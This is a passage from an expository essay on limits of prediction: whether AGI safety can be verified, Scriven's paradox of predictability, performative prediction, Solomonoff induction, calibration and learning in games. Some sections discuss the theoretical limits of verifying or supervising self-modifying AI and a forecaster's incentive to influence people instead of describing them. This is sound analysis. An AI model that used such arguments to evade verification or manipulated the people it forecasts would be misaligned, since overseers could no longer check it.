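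Melo and colleagues recognise that a finite check may take too long and suggest a limit of around 2^80. A computer that performs a billion billion steps a second could check 2^80 cases in two weeks if each took one step. But 80 bits, which have 2^80 possible values, hold only ten characters of ordinary text, so a system small enough to check this way would be far simpler than a language model. Larger systems need proofs that cover many cases at once.

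### Does generality rule out verification?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* takes the opposite position. It accepts that safety is decidable for any one fixed, finite system, although checking it may take too long. Its objection to Melo's proposal is that an AGI that rewrites itself may become a different finite system, so a certificate would have to cover all such systems. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. The reason is much the same as for an agent with expandable memory, since any run that stops fits into some finite structure.

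The objection works against a system that can grow without limit, but not against one whose designers have fixed its maximum size and number of steps, as Melo's team recommends. The two sides are describing different machines. The paper defines an AGI as Turing-complete and capable of open-ended self-modification, which excludes any system with fixed limits, however capable.

The paper's main theorem about self-modification treats it as a rule that turns any program into a new version. The theorem assumes three things:

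- What the new version computes depends only on what the old one computes, not on how its code is written.
- The rule makes at least one safe program unsafe.
- A program that runs forever without any output counts as unsafe, and its new version is unsafe too.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the change alters its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of having the same status before and after the change.

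This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that no algorithm can tell whether the next version will be safe, even if the current version is known to be. In the paper's own example, a program is "safe" if it stops on every input. The rule keeps the program's answer to the input 0 but makes it run forever on all other inputs, so every new version is unsafe, and a Predictor that always outputs "unsafe" is always right. The undecidable question is whether the *current* version is safe, which the paper's conclusion assumes we already know.

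The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose the old version's answer to the input 0 is the text of a program, and the new version runs that program before doing anything else. The old version may be safe, but whether the new one always stops depends on an arbitrary program. A rule might instead accept a new version only if it comes with a valid proof of safety, and otherwise keep the old one. Such a rule never makes a safe program unsafe, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The system can keep changing what it computes, but it will reject safe improvements that come without a proof.

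The paper also argues that a second AGI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because the supervisor would be equally unverifiable and would need its own supervisor. This argument assumes that a supervisor must work out everything about the system without help. A proof checker can be a small, fixed program, even if finding the proofs takes a far more capable system.

In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues rely on the premise that any AGI must be computationally universal. In Presburger arithmetic, a theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, every question is decidable. They argue that systems limited to this arithmetic are predictable but not expressive enough for general intelligence. A universal system will encounter statements it can neither prove nor refute,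 and will have to rely on rules of thumb or outside data, which may make its results unpredictable. They conclude that misalignment is inevitable.

Even if the premise is true, it doesn't support such a strong conclusion. A program that uses a rule of thumb when it can't find a proof is still following its code, and a Predictor with a copy of that code can run the same rule. Universality makes some questions about a system undecidable when they cover all possible inputs, but it doesn't show that the system will do anything harmful on the inputs it receives. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues themselves make a forecast about such systems when they recommend many competing AIs. They say the probability of all of them becoming harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. That would require the systems to fail more or less independently, which undecidability can't establish.

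Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove a more precise result in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, where the AI system is the Predictor rather than the Target. The system receives a program and outputs either whether the program always stops or "don't know". They call the system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can have all three properties.

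The proof constructs a program, G, from the AI system, A. G takes as input a program *p* and what may be a record of A examining *p*. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that *p* always stops, G runs *p* on that same input and outputs something different from what *p* outputs. Otherwise, G stops immediately. If A is accurate, G always stops, because it runs only programs that always stop. But A can never reach that verdict about G. If it did, someone could give G its own text and the record of that verdict, and G would have to output something different from its own output.

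Anyone who trusts A can follow this argument and conclude that G always stops, so people can solve a problem that A can't. The same argument works if "always stops" is replaced by "never enters a harmful state", provided that A always finishes and never enters a harmful state itself. The problem remains even if A is allowed to give approximate probabilities. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that if A always finishes and the probabilities of stopping it gives are always within 0.25 of the true ones, then A always abstains on some program that stops with probability at least 99%.

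The conclusion depends heavily on the definition of human-level reasoning, because a single contrived program is enough to make a system fail the test. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Being human gives people no special advantage in proving that G stops. Their proof assumes that A is accurate, and a second AI system that made the same assumption could give the same proof. That second system would still fail on a program built from its own code.

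## Can an agent that learns of a prediction always falsify it?

An agent can falsify a prediction if it learns of the prediction in time, can still act differently, and wants to prove the prediction wrong. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. It flashes red if someone feeds it the prediction "green", and green if someone feeds it "red". Such a box would be easy to build and would falsify every prediction it received.

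The box resembles D, the program from the halting proof, except that it receives the Predictor's verdict instead of running a copy of the Predictor to get it. Nothing about the box is undecidable, since anyone who knows which prediction it will receive can tell which light it will flash. The only Predictor bound to fail is the one whose own prediction goes into the box. That Predictor needs the input to work out the flash, but the input is the prediction it is trying to make, so more data or a faster computer would not help.

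Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability because, in a deterministic world, a Predictor with complete information should apparently be able to predict the box as well as anything else. It is harder to say whether an agent can also falsify a prediction that nobody reveals to it.

### Scriven's argument

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a machine can't fully predict its own future, partly because it can't contain a complete description of itself that includes the act of making that description. He also used Gödel's work to argue that a computer can't tell in advance whether it will later be able to answer a certain question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reply that a designer could build a better predictor that answers all such questions with an error message, and that this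 response would be easy to predict.

The brain researcher Donald MacKay argued in 1960 that people need not accept even a correct prediction of their own choice, because accepting the prediction would change the brain state it was based on. He concluded that statements about future human choices are neither true nor false beforehand. Rummens and Cuypers find this implausible, because MacKay counts a prediction as true only if it would still be true after the person had heard and believed it.

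Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that some choices are unpredictable in principle even if the Predictor never announces anything. His first example is an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a bad record. The driver can infer that the agent expects another accident, and may drive more carefully as a result. But an agent may not need even this much of a hint:

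1. Suppose an agent has to choose Left or Right, and cares more about surprising the Predictor than about which of the two it chooses.
2. The agent knows what information the Predictor has, and has time to work out what follows from it.
3. If the information implies that the agent will choose Left, the agent works this out and chooses Right.
4. So the information either implies a false prediction or doesn't imply any.

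Scriven considered this much stronger than the familiar point that publishing a forecast can make it false. He wrote, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

Scriven used an experiment to answer the objection that an all-knowing Predictor would name the one action the agent could not avoid. Someone guesses whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven does the opposite. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing Predictor would have announced. After ten rounds, Scriven has falsified every guess, and there is only 1 chance in 1,024 that none of them matched the Predictor's announcement. This makes a good case that a person can defy any announced prediction of this kind. To defy a secret prediction, though, the person must first work out what it is.

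### The Compatibility Premise

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson replied that Scriven had overlooked how much calculation this takes. They call the agent the avoider. They point out that Scriven states only one of the two sets of conditions his argument needs.

As Scriven says, the avoider needs complete information, perfect reliability and enough calculation to reproduce the prediction, but the Predictor needs all of these too. If the Predictor runs out of time, its failure shows only that it was not good enough for this avoider, and a better one might succeed. Both can have complete information and make no mistakes. Whether both can do enough calculation is less clear, because the amount each needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven's argument requires some pair of amounts with which both can finish, an assumption that Lewis and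 Richardson call the Compatibility Premise.

Suppose each side can find out what the other will do only by simulating the other's entire calculation, and that the simulation takes at least one step more than the calculation itself. The Predictor then needs at least 1,001 steps to simulate an avoider that can take 1,000. The avoider would need at least 1,002 to simulate that Predictor. Either side can have enough steps to simulate a given opponent, but the two can't both have enough to simulate each other.

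Lewis and Richardson illustrate this with two diagrams. The horizontal axis shows how much calculation the avoider can do, and the vertical axis how much the Predictor can do. In the first diagram, the region where the Predictor finishes overlaps with the region where the avoider finishes, so the premise is true. In the second, the regions don't overlap, and at every point at least one side fails to finish. There are four possible results:

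| | Avoider finishes | Avoider doesn't finish |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor finishes** | The prediction is false (possible only if the premise is true) | The prediction is right |
| **Predictor doesn't finish** | The Predictor can only guess, and the avoider can do the opposite of any guess it can reproduce | Guess against guess |

Lewis and Richardson find no reason to believe the premise, and they take its leading to Scriven's conclusion as a reason to reject it. That alone might not persuade someone who finds the conclusion plausible, but the top left result is also contradictory in a deterministic world. If both the Predictor and the avoider finish, the prediction must be right, because the Predictor started from complete and true information and made no mistakes, and it must also be wrong, because the avoider falsified it.

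They suspect that the premise goes unnoticed because "Both can do enough calculation to finish" is ambiguous. It may mean that the Predictor can do enough against any given avoider, and the avoider enough against any given Predictor, which is true and harmless. It may also mean that both can do enough against each other, which is the Compatibility Premise.

A common response to Scriven is that the Predictor should work out its prediction and then reverse it. Lewis and Richardson reject this because the Predictor must settle on a final prediction, however many times it reverses itself, and an avoider that does enough calculation can reproduce that final prediction.

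Lewis and Richardson also consider an unlimited avoider, who postpones the choice until the calculation is finished, however long it takes. No Predictor could beat this avoider, because no finite amount of calculation would be enough. But if an avoider can be unlimited, so can a Predictor. When an unlimited avoider meets an unlimited Predictor, neither can finish, since if one did, the other could eventually finish too and the premise would be true after all. An unlimited avoider would therefore have to be able to calculate forever, which they do not accept as possible even in principle.

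They concede that for every Predictor there is a possible avoider that it can't predict, but they deny that a single avoider could defeat every Predictor. This difference in the order of "every" and "some" also matters for the halting theorem. So the agent's success against a secret prediction depends on whether it can out-calculate the Predictor.

Rummens and Cuypers object that the paradox doesn't depend on speed. If the Predictor must commit to a prediction at a fixed time and the agent then learns it, the agent doesn't need to calculate anything to falsify it. This is true of the red and green box, but it doesn't defend Scriven's claim about secret predictions, which is what Lewis and Richardson were replying to.

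### What the paradox shows about determinism

Rummens and Cuypers distinguish between a predictor outside the universe and one embedded in it. An outside predictor's forecast is not a physical event, so it can't affect the box. An embedded predictor's forecast is one of the causes of the flash. If *P* is the forecast colour and *f*(*P*) is the colour the box flashes in response, the forecast is true only if *P* = *f*(*P*). This equation has no solution for the box, because *f* turns red into green and green into red. Both colours are solutions for a "fatalist" box, which flashes whatever colour it receives.

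The embedded predictor may know what will happen. Suppose it prints "red" by default whenever it can't find a solution. It can then foresee that it will print "red" and the box will flash green, but printing "green" would make that prediction false. In *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (2022), Rummens adds that such a predictor can have the right answer stored in its memory and be unable to reveal it. A predictor inside the universe can therefore predict the box, as long as it keeps its answer from reaching the box. Rummens also denies that undecidability is at the root of every version of the paradox, since some versions are fully decidable. The box is clearly one of them, because it has only two possible inputs.

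Ismael argues that no embedded system could be a perfect predictor anyway. In Newton's physics, no list of facts about the past is enough to determine the future, because a body missing from the list could exert a force that changes the result. The predictor would also have to know that its list is complete, and no amount of exploring can establish that. In Einstein's special relativity, nothing travels faster than light. If the box flashes one second after the prediction, light from a distant event can reach the box during that second but too late to have reached the predictor before it made the prediction, so the predictor can't have had all the information that determines the flash.

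Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, replies that the predictor could guess the missing facts without knowing them. Suppose Avi guesses the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe at some past moment. Her colleague Trey plans to calculate from her guess which light the box will flash, and to feed the result into the box. If he calculates correctly and the box works, Avi's guess must have been wrong. But the past state is already settled, and it is hard to see how Trey's plan could stop her from guessing it correctly. Dorst thinks earlier solutions are inadequate because they don't explain this.

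Dorst's own explanation relies on Humeanism, the view, named after the philosopher David Hume, that the laws of nature only summarise everything that ever happens. Avi's guess and the flash that follows are part of what the laws summarise, so the guess helps to make itself wrong. Dorst compares this to guessing which melody a pianist is playing by striking a key on the same piano. The explanation works only if the future doesn't exist yet, which Dorst admits seems to conflict with some of our best physical theories.

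A simpler explanation is that Trey's calculation fails, and that nothing retroactively makes Avi's guess wrong. If Avi's guess is right, a correct calculation of the flash has to include the result of that same calculation, which the box then reverses. No result can match its own reverse, so Trey will either make a mistake or never finish.

Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, also hold that we can resolve the paradox without denying that a perfect predictor is possible. They point out that the paradox doesn't depend on determinism, since the same problem arises if a being receives information from the future, without calculating anything, and tells the box what it will do. They compare this to someone claiming to have correctly predicted that you will eat eggs tomorrow morning, and adding that hearing the prediction will make you decide against eggs.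 That description is incoherent whether or not the world is deterministic. The most economical reading seems to be that a perfect predictor could exist alongside the box but could not tell the box the truth about the box's next flash.

### Forecasts that remain true after publication

In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, showed that a public forecast can take people's reactions into account and still come true. Rummens and Cuypers's suggestion that equations like *P* = *f*(*P*) generally have no solution is therefore too pessimistic for forecasts about groups, which can react a little more or a little less.

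Suppose a pollster forecasts that a share *p* of voters will vote yes in a referendum. Suppose also that some voters like to join the winning side, and that the actual share is 0.3 + 0.5*p*. If the pollster announces 40%, then 50% vote yes. But if the pollster announces 60%, the actual share is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, so the forecast is correct. A forecast that is still true after people have reacted to it is called a fixed point.

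There is always a fixed point if the reaction is continuous, meaning that gradual changes in the forecast never make the result jump. The result can't be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%. So as the pollster's forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the result starts at or above the forecast and ends at or below it. Because the result never jumps, the two must be equal somewhere in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once.

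The red and green box has no such point because its reaction jumps. Suppose the box is given a forecast probability of green, and flashes red if the forecast is above 50% and green otherwise. The actual probability of green is then 100% for forecasts up to 50% and 0% for higher ones, so it never equals the forecast.

Scriven pointed out that elections may involve similar jumps, since voters may care mainly about who is ahead. Suppose 55% of voters privately support a candidate, but 10% of all voters would desert her if the forecast showed her winning. She would then receive 45% of the vote if the forecast were above 50% and 55% otherwise, so no exact forecast could come true. If only 3% would desert her, the pollster could correctly announce 52%.

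He also objected that Simon's pollster succeeds only by knowing how the voters would vote without a forecast and how they react to one, neither of which the voters know. A voter rich enough to repeat the pollster's research could falsify the prediction. But in an electorate of a million, one changed vote moves the result by 0.0001 percentage points, so this matters only if the pollster claims to predict the exact count.

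A reaction can also have several fixed points. If a respected forecaster announces that few customers will withdraw their money from a bank, few may do so. If the same forecaster announces a run on the bank, most may rush to withdraw. Either forecast could come true, depending on which one the forecaster chose to announce.

### Learning from the reaction

A pollster who doesn't know how voters react to predictions can try to learn this by making repeated predictions. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues studied this approach in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if it changes what it predicts. For instance, a bank's model of who will repay a loan may lead applicants to change the details it relies on. The bank then retrains the model on the new data, applicants react again, and so on.

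In the referendum example, retraining means announcing the result of the previous vote. Starting from 40%, the successive forecasts are 50%, 55%, 57.5% and 58.75%. The distance from 60% halves every time because a one-point change in the forecast changes the result by half a point.

If voters react more strongly, retraining may never settle. Suppose they prefer to oppose the expected winner, and the share voting yes is 1.25 − 1.5*p*, or the nearest possible share if this falls outside 0% to 100%. A forecast of 50% would come true. But if the pollster starts with a forecast of 60%, the results are 35%, 72.5% and 16.25%, and then alternate between 100% and 0% forever.

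Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining always settles on a single stable model if ε is less than γ/β. Here ε measures how strongly people react, as the most that the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. The other two numbers, γ and β, describe the error measure that retraining minimises. Its slope changes by at least γ when the settings change by one unit, so a large γ means that the best settings stand out clearly. The slope changes by at most β when either the settings or the data change by one unit. For the pollster, with squared error, γ/β is 1, so the condition holds if voters react by half a point per point but not if they react by one and a half.

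The theorem guarantees that retraining will settle if the condition is met and the error measure has a single clear minimum. Retraining may also settle when the condition isn't met. The error measure for a large neural network usually has no single clear minimum, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining one will settle.

A forecaster can sometimes get past the limit by also using older data. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows that retraining on data from several earlier rounds can settle when retraining on only the latest round does not. With the contrarian voters, for example, if the pollster's first two forecasts are 60% and 35%, and every later forecast is the average of the last two results, the forecasts gradually approach 50%. But when a forecast covers many quantities at once and reactions are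 strong, a fixed point may be hard to find. In the worst case, finding one is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium (a combination of strategies in a game from which no player would gain by changing alone), and nobody knows a fast general method for doing that.

A true forecast also doesn't always have the smallest error. Suppose the pollster's score is the average squared error over individual voters, with a yes counting as 1 and a no as 0. In the first example, announcing 60% gives an average error of 0.24. Announcing 100% leads 80% to vote yes, and the average error falls to 0.20. The second forecast is false, but its error is smaller because it makes voters more alike and so easier to predict. A forecaster who cares only about the score therefore has a reason to influence people instead of describing them. For this reason, Perdomo and colleagues distinguish models that are stable under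 retraining from models with the smallest error once people have reacted.

### What secrecy and randomness change

The Predictor can correctly predict the red and green box just by keeping its prediction secret. If an agent can reproduce the Predictor's calculation in time, the Predictor also has to hide some of its data or its method. Scriven accepted that the avoider can fail if it is wrong about what the Predictor knows.

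But a secret prediction is useful only if someone eventually acts on it, and acting on it may reveal it, as the insurance agent's refusal does. Scriven advised a Predictor with secret information about an opponent to wait until using it would bring a very large gain, because the advantage is lost once the opponent notices.

An agent that knows nothing about the prediction can still protect itself against being predicted by choosing at random. With *n* equally likely options, the Predictor can't be right more than one time in *n* on average. Scriven's example is a country that can protect only one city at a time, with a 75% chance of stopping an attack there. If the attacker picks a city at random, the defence succeeds 37.5% of the time with two cities and 15% with five. Lewis and Richardson point out that choosing at random makes the agent only as unpredictable as the device it uses to randomise.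 It doesn't support Scriven's claim that there is a further kind of unpredictability.

Random choice also leaves the probabilities predictable. If an agent tosses a fair coin to choose between Left and Right, the Predictor can publish a 50% forecast for Left and the forecast will stay true. Scriven thought that an agent could falsify such forecasts too, by choosing Left (100 − *r*)% of the time when the Predictor announces that the agent will choose it *r*% of the time, but this fails when *r* is 50. To falsify every forecast, the agent needs a reaction that jumps, such as always choosing Left when the forecast is 50% or lower and always choosing Right when it is higher. If the agent's reaction has no jump, at least one forecast will stay true when announced, by the same argument as for the pollster.

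## Can a predictor learn an agent from its past behaviour?

A Predictor that has only a record of the Target's past behaviour can't be certain of the next action, but it may still settle on the right rule after a limited number of mistakes. This depends on whether the Target follows a fixed rule, tries to make the forecasts wrong, or is itself learning to predict the Predictor.

### Targets that follow a rule

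Suppose the Target follows a program that outputs Left or Right in each round. Before each round, the Predictor looks at the Target's past outputs and gives a probability for Right. An ideal Predictor would become increasingly certain of the correct output, whatever program the Target followed.

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no algorithm can learn to predict every agent that follows a computable rule. The proof was part of his criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to reduce learning from experience to formal rules. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version. For any Predictor that is an algorithm, a programmer can write a Target that runs a copy of the Predictor on the record so far and outputs whichever word the copy gives the lower probability. The Target follows a computable rule, but the Predictor never gives the Target's next word a probability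 above 50%, however long the record gets.

As with other diagonal arguments, no single Target defeats every Predictor, because someone could build a Predictor that contains the Target's rule. Putnam's Target also has to compute more than the Predictor, since it runs the Predictor in every round.

A Predictor with enough computing time can learn every Target that has less. Suppose the Target's program takes at most *n*³ steps to choose its *n*th word. The Predictor can go through a list of all programs, discard any that exceed this limit, and use the first one that matches the Target's past words to predict the next. Every wrong prediction eliminates a program, so the Predictor makes only finitely many mistakes. But if the right program is the millionth on the list, the Predictor could make almost a million mistakes.

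Weighting the programs greatly reduces this number. The Predictor gives the *k*th program a starting weight of 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), so that all the weights add up to 1. A program loses all its weight when it makes a mistake. The probability the Predictor gives to Right is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs predicting Right. Whenever it gives the actual word a probability of 50% or less, at least half of the remaining weight disappears. If the millionth program is the correct one, it always keeps its starting weight of about one trillionth. Halving the total weight forty times would leave less than that, so the Predictor can give the actual word a probability of 50% or less at most 39 times.

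Sterkenburg proves a more general version for programs that output probabilities. The penalty in each round is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the word that occurred. For every sequence, however long, the weighted mixture's total penalty exceeds that of any program in it by at most the negative logarithm of that program's starting weight.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed using such a mixture for all computable rules, with no time limit. This method, called Solomonoff induction, would learn every computable Target, so by Putnam's argument it can't be an algorithm. Without a time limit, the Predictor can't tell whether a program that hasn't yet produced its next word is slow or stuck, and no program can list exactly those programs that never get stuck.

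Leonid Levin later made a version of Solomonoff's idea rigorous by allowing programs that may get stuck. A computer can run all of them side by side and add each one's contribution when it arrives. The sum rises towards the correct value, but nobody can tell how much is still missing. A forecast is one such sum divided by another, so an approximate forecast may be too high or too low by an unknown amount. Sterkenburg concludes that the attempt to make a universal predictor computable fails. He also points out that even the ideal version assumes the world generates its patterns computably, which is hard to check.

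### Cheap programs that look random

A Target can be too hard to learn even if it does very little calculation. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved this in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1989), assuming that certain widely used ciphers are secure. With these ciphers, anyone can encrypt a message, but only someone with a secret key can decrypt it.

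RSA encryption works even with tiny numbers. To encrypt a number from 0 to 32, we raise it to the third power and keep the remainder after division by 33. The number 5 becomes 26, because 125 is 3 × 33 + 26. To decrypt 26, we raise it to the seventh power and again keep the remainder, which gives 5. Anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out that the secret exponent is 7, so real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long that nobody knows how to factor.

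Suppose the Target receives an encrypted number in each round, decrypts it, and outputs Right if the result is odd and Left if it is even. For example, 26 decrypts to 5, so the Target outputs Right, and 17 decrypts to 8, so it outputs Left. The Predictor sees the encrypted numbers and the Target's past outputs but doesn't have the key.

A record of a million rounds does not help, because the Predictor could have produced one just like it by encrypting a million numbers of its own. An efficient method that used such a record to predict the next word noticeably better than a coin toss could therefore extract information about secret messages from public information alone. For RSA, cryptographers have proved that anyone who could reliably gain even this small advantage could recover the whole message, so an efficient Predictor for this Target would break the cipher.

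Kearns and Valiant showed that the same is true of some very simple kinds of Target, including the finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. Nobody has proved that the ciphers are secure, and a large quantum computer could break RSA using Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm. But the argument works for any cipher of this type, including newer ones with no known quantum attack.

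How hard such a Target is to predict depends on the Predictor's access to it. If the Predictor has the source code, including the key, it can work out the next word as easily as the Target can. A copy to experiment on sometimes helps too. Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that someone who can restart a finite automaton and choose its inputs can efficiently learn to predict it. But she and Michael Kharitonov later showed that experiments don't help with Targets that calculate with logical formulas, if the ciphers are secure.

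In this example, every choice the Target makes depends on the key. An agent that sends encrypted messages may still be easy to predict in every other respect, such as when it sends them and to whom.

### Targets that try to make forecasts fail

A Predictor that can't reliably name the next word might still be calibrated, meaning that Right follows about 70% of the forecasts that give it a 70% chance, about 20% of those that give it a 20% chance, and so on. But in 1985 the statisticians David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed that no Predictor that works without randomness can be calibrated against every Target.

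*A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) builds on a counterexample in which a Target reacts to forecasts much like the red and green box. The Target outputs Right whenever the forecast for Right is below 50%, and Left otherwise, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. If the Predictor's method uses no randomness, a Target that knows the method can work out the forecasts itself and doesn't need to hear them.

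Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a Predictor that tosses coins can be calibrated against every Target. The Target may know the Predictor's method and all its past forecasts, but must choose its next word before learning how the coins landed. In *Calibrated Forecasts*, Hart (2022) recalls that Foster and Vohra's paper was rejected many times on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and was published seven years after the first technical report.

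Hart says the simplest method is one he and Dean Foster describe in *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2021). Suppose the Predictor announces only multiples of 10%. For each forecast, it counts how many more or fewer Rights have followed than the forecast implies. Say there have been three too many after forecasts of 60% and one too few after forecasts of 70%. The Predictor then announces 60% with probability 1/4 and 70% with probability 3/4.

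If the Target outputs Right, the 60% count gets worse or the 70% count gets better, depending on which forecast the Predictor announced. If the Target outputs Left, the effects are reversed. The 60% count is three times as far off, but the Predictor is three times as likely to announce 70%, so on average the two effects nearly cancel, whichever word the Target outputs. The Predictor can always find either a forecast whose count is exactly right or two neighbouring forecasts like 60% and 70%, because there can never be too few Rights after a forecast of 0% or too many after a forecast of 100%. In the long run, the only error left comes from rounding forecasts to multiples of 10%.

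Hart also gives a proof that doesn't provide a method. If the Predictor knew the Target's strategy, it could announce the true probability of Right in each round, so the Predictor has a good strategy against each Target. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, then implies that a single strategy is good against every Target. Having a good strategy for each case doesn't usually imply that one strategy is good for all of them, as the halting theorem shows. The implication holds here because the game has finitely many rounds and options, and because both sides may randomise. The proof also shows that *N*³ rounds are enough to guarantee an average error of at most 1/*N*, which means 1,000 rounds for an error of ten percentage points and a million for an error of one.

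### Why calibration is not enough

If a Predictor can be calibrated against every Target, calibration can't show that it has understood the Target. For example, a Predictor that always announces 50% is perfectly calibrated on the alternating machine from the first section, because half of the machine's outputs are Right. A Predictor that always knows which word comes next is no better calibrated than this one.

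Foster and Hart (2023) use the same example, with rain on alternate days, and compare the two forecasters by their Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where Right counts as 1 and Left as 0. It is the sum of two parts. The calibration part measures how far each forecast is from the share of Rights that actually followed it. The refinement part measures how mixed the results were after each forecast. The table adds a third Predictor, invented for comparison, that always announces 70% before Right and 40% before Left:

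| Forecast for Right | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% before Right, 0% before Left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% before Right, 40% before Left | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |

The third Predictor is badly calibrated but has a better score than the one that always announces 50%, because its forecasts distinguish the two cases perfectly. Foster and Hart give a simple way to correct such forecasts, which they call calibeating. Whenever the old Predictor announces 70%, a new Predictor announces how often Right followed its earlier 70% forecasts. Here that share is 100% from the second time on. In general, the new Predictor's score approaches the refinement part of the old one's, whatever the Target does. But the method can't add a distinction that the old Predictor failed to make.

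Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, examine whether these results depend on squaring the errors. Squared error is one of many proper scoring rules, which are penalties that a forecaster can expect to minimise by announcing the true probability. They prove that a Predictor that is calibrated for squared errors is also calibrated for every proper scoring rule with limited penalties. But they also give an example in which one forecaster calibeats another under squared errors and not under a different rule. Other methods calibeat under all of these rules.

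They also explain how calibration helps someone who makes decisions by treating each forecast as the true probability. If the forecasts are calibrated, this person would have gained almost nothing by consistently reading "70%" as some other number, whatever the decisions are about, as long as the stakes are limited. Always announcing 50% is calibrated on the alternating machine, but a person who acts on those forecasts still misses the chance to win every round.

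A Predictor that doesn't use randomness can meet a weaker standard, which Foster and Hart call continuous calibration. This standard treats nearby forecasts, such as 49.9% and 50.1%, as nearly the same. The Target in Oakes and Dawid's counterexample does opposite things after these two forecasts, but a Predictor whose forecasts move back and forth across 50% can still match the average result.

### Combining several methods

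A Predictor can combine many methods, instead of looking for one correct method, and try to do almost as well as the best of them. Its regret is its number of errors minus the best method's. The Predictor starts by giving each of its *N* methods the same weight. In each round it chooses a method with probability proportional to the method's weight and announces that method's prediction. It then multiplies the weight of every method that was wrong by the same factor, slightly below 1.

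Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi explain in their textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006) why this works. Write the factor as *e*^(−*η*), where *η* is a small positive number. If the Predictor often has a high chance of being wrong, methods with a large share of the weight must often be wrong, so the total weight shrinks quickly. But the total can never be smaller than the weight of the best method, which shrinks only when that method is wrong. Comparing the two shows that, over *T* rounds, the expected regret is at most

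(ln *N*)/*η* + *ηT*/8.

The best choice of *η* is the square root of (8 ln *N*)/*T*, which makes this limit equal to the square root of (*T* ln *N*)/2.

For *N* = 100 methods and *T* = 10,000 rounds, ln *N* is about 4.605, so the limit is the square root of 23,026, or about 152. The Predictor multiplies a method's weight by about 0.94 each time that method is wrong. On average, it makes at most about 152 more errors than the best method, which is about 1.5% of the rounds. With a million methods, the limit would be only about 263.

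The guarantee holds even if the Target knows the weights, as long as it doesn't know which method the Predictor will choose in the current round. The Predictor must therefore choose at random here too. If the only methods are "always Left" and "always Right", a Target that can work out the Predictor's choice can make the Predictor wrong in all 10,000 rounds, even though one of the two methods is wrong at most 5,000 times. A Predictor that chooses at random using the weights makes at most about 5,059 errors on average.

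The guarantee is only relative. If all 100 methods are wrong half the time, the Predictor may also do no better than tossing a coin. The comparison also uses the Target's actual record. If the Target reacts to forecasts, it might have behaved quite differently towards a Predictor that had followed a single method from the start, and the bound doesn't cover that.

### Targets that are also learning

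Learning is also harder when two agents are trying to learn each other's behaviour, because each changes what it does as it learns instead of following a fixed rule.

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered players who repeat the same game forever. Each player starts with probabilities for the strategies the others might be using, updates them after every round, and always chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players will learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives a positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. Under the same condition, they will eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium.

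*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes one of Kalai and Lehrer's examples. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better in a single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until their opponent defects if that happens sooner, and then defect forever. The best response to this belief is a strategy of the same kind, so each player uses a strategy that the other considered possible.

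In 1997 John Nachbar objected that this condition is hard to meet in many other games. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) illustrates his point with matching pennies. Two players, A and B, each show heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they don't. Suppose each player believes that the other is tossing a biased coin, and tries to learn the bias. In almost every round, one of the two choices will have a slightly higher expected payoff, so a rational player will choose it with certainty. Neither player is then tossing a coin, and each is using a strategy that the other had ruled out.

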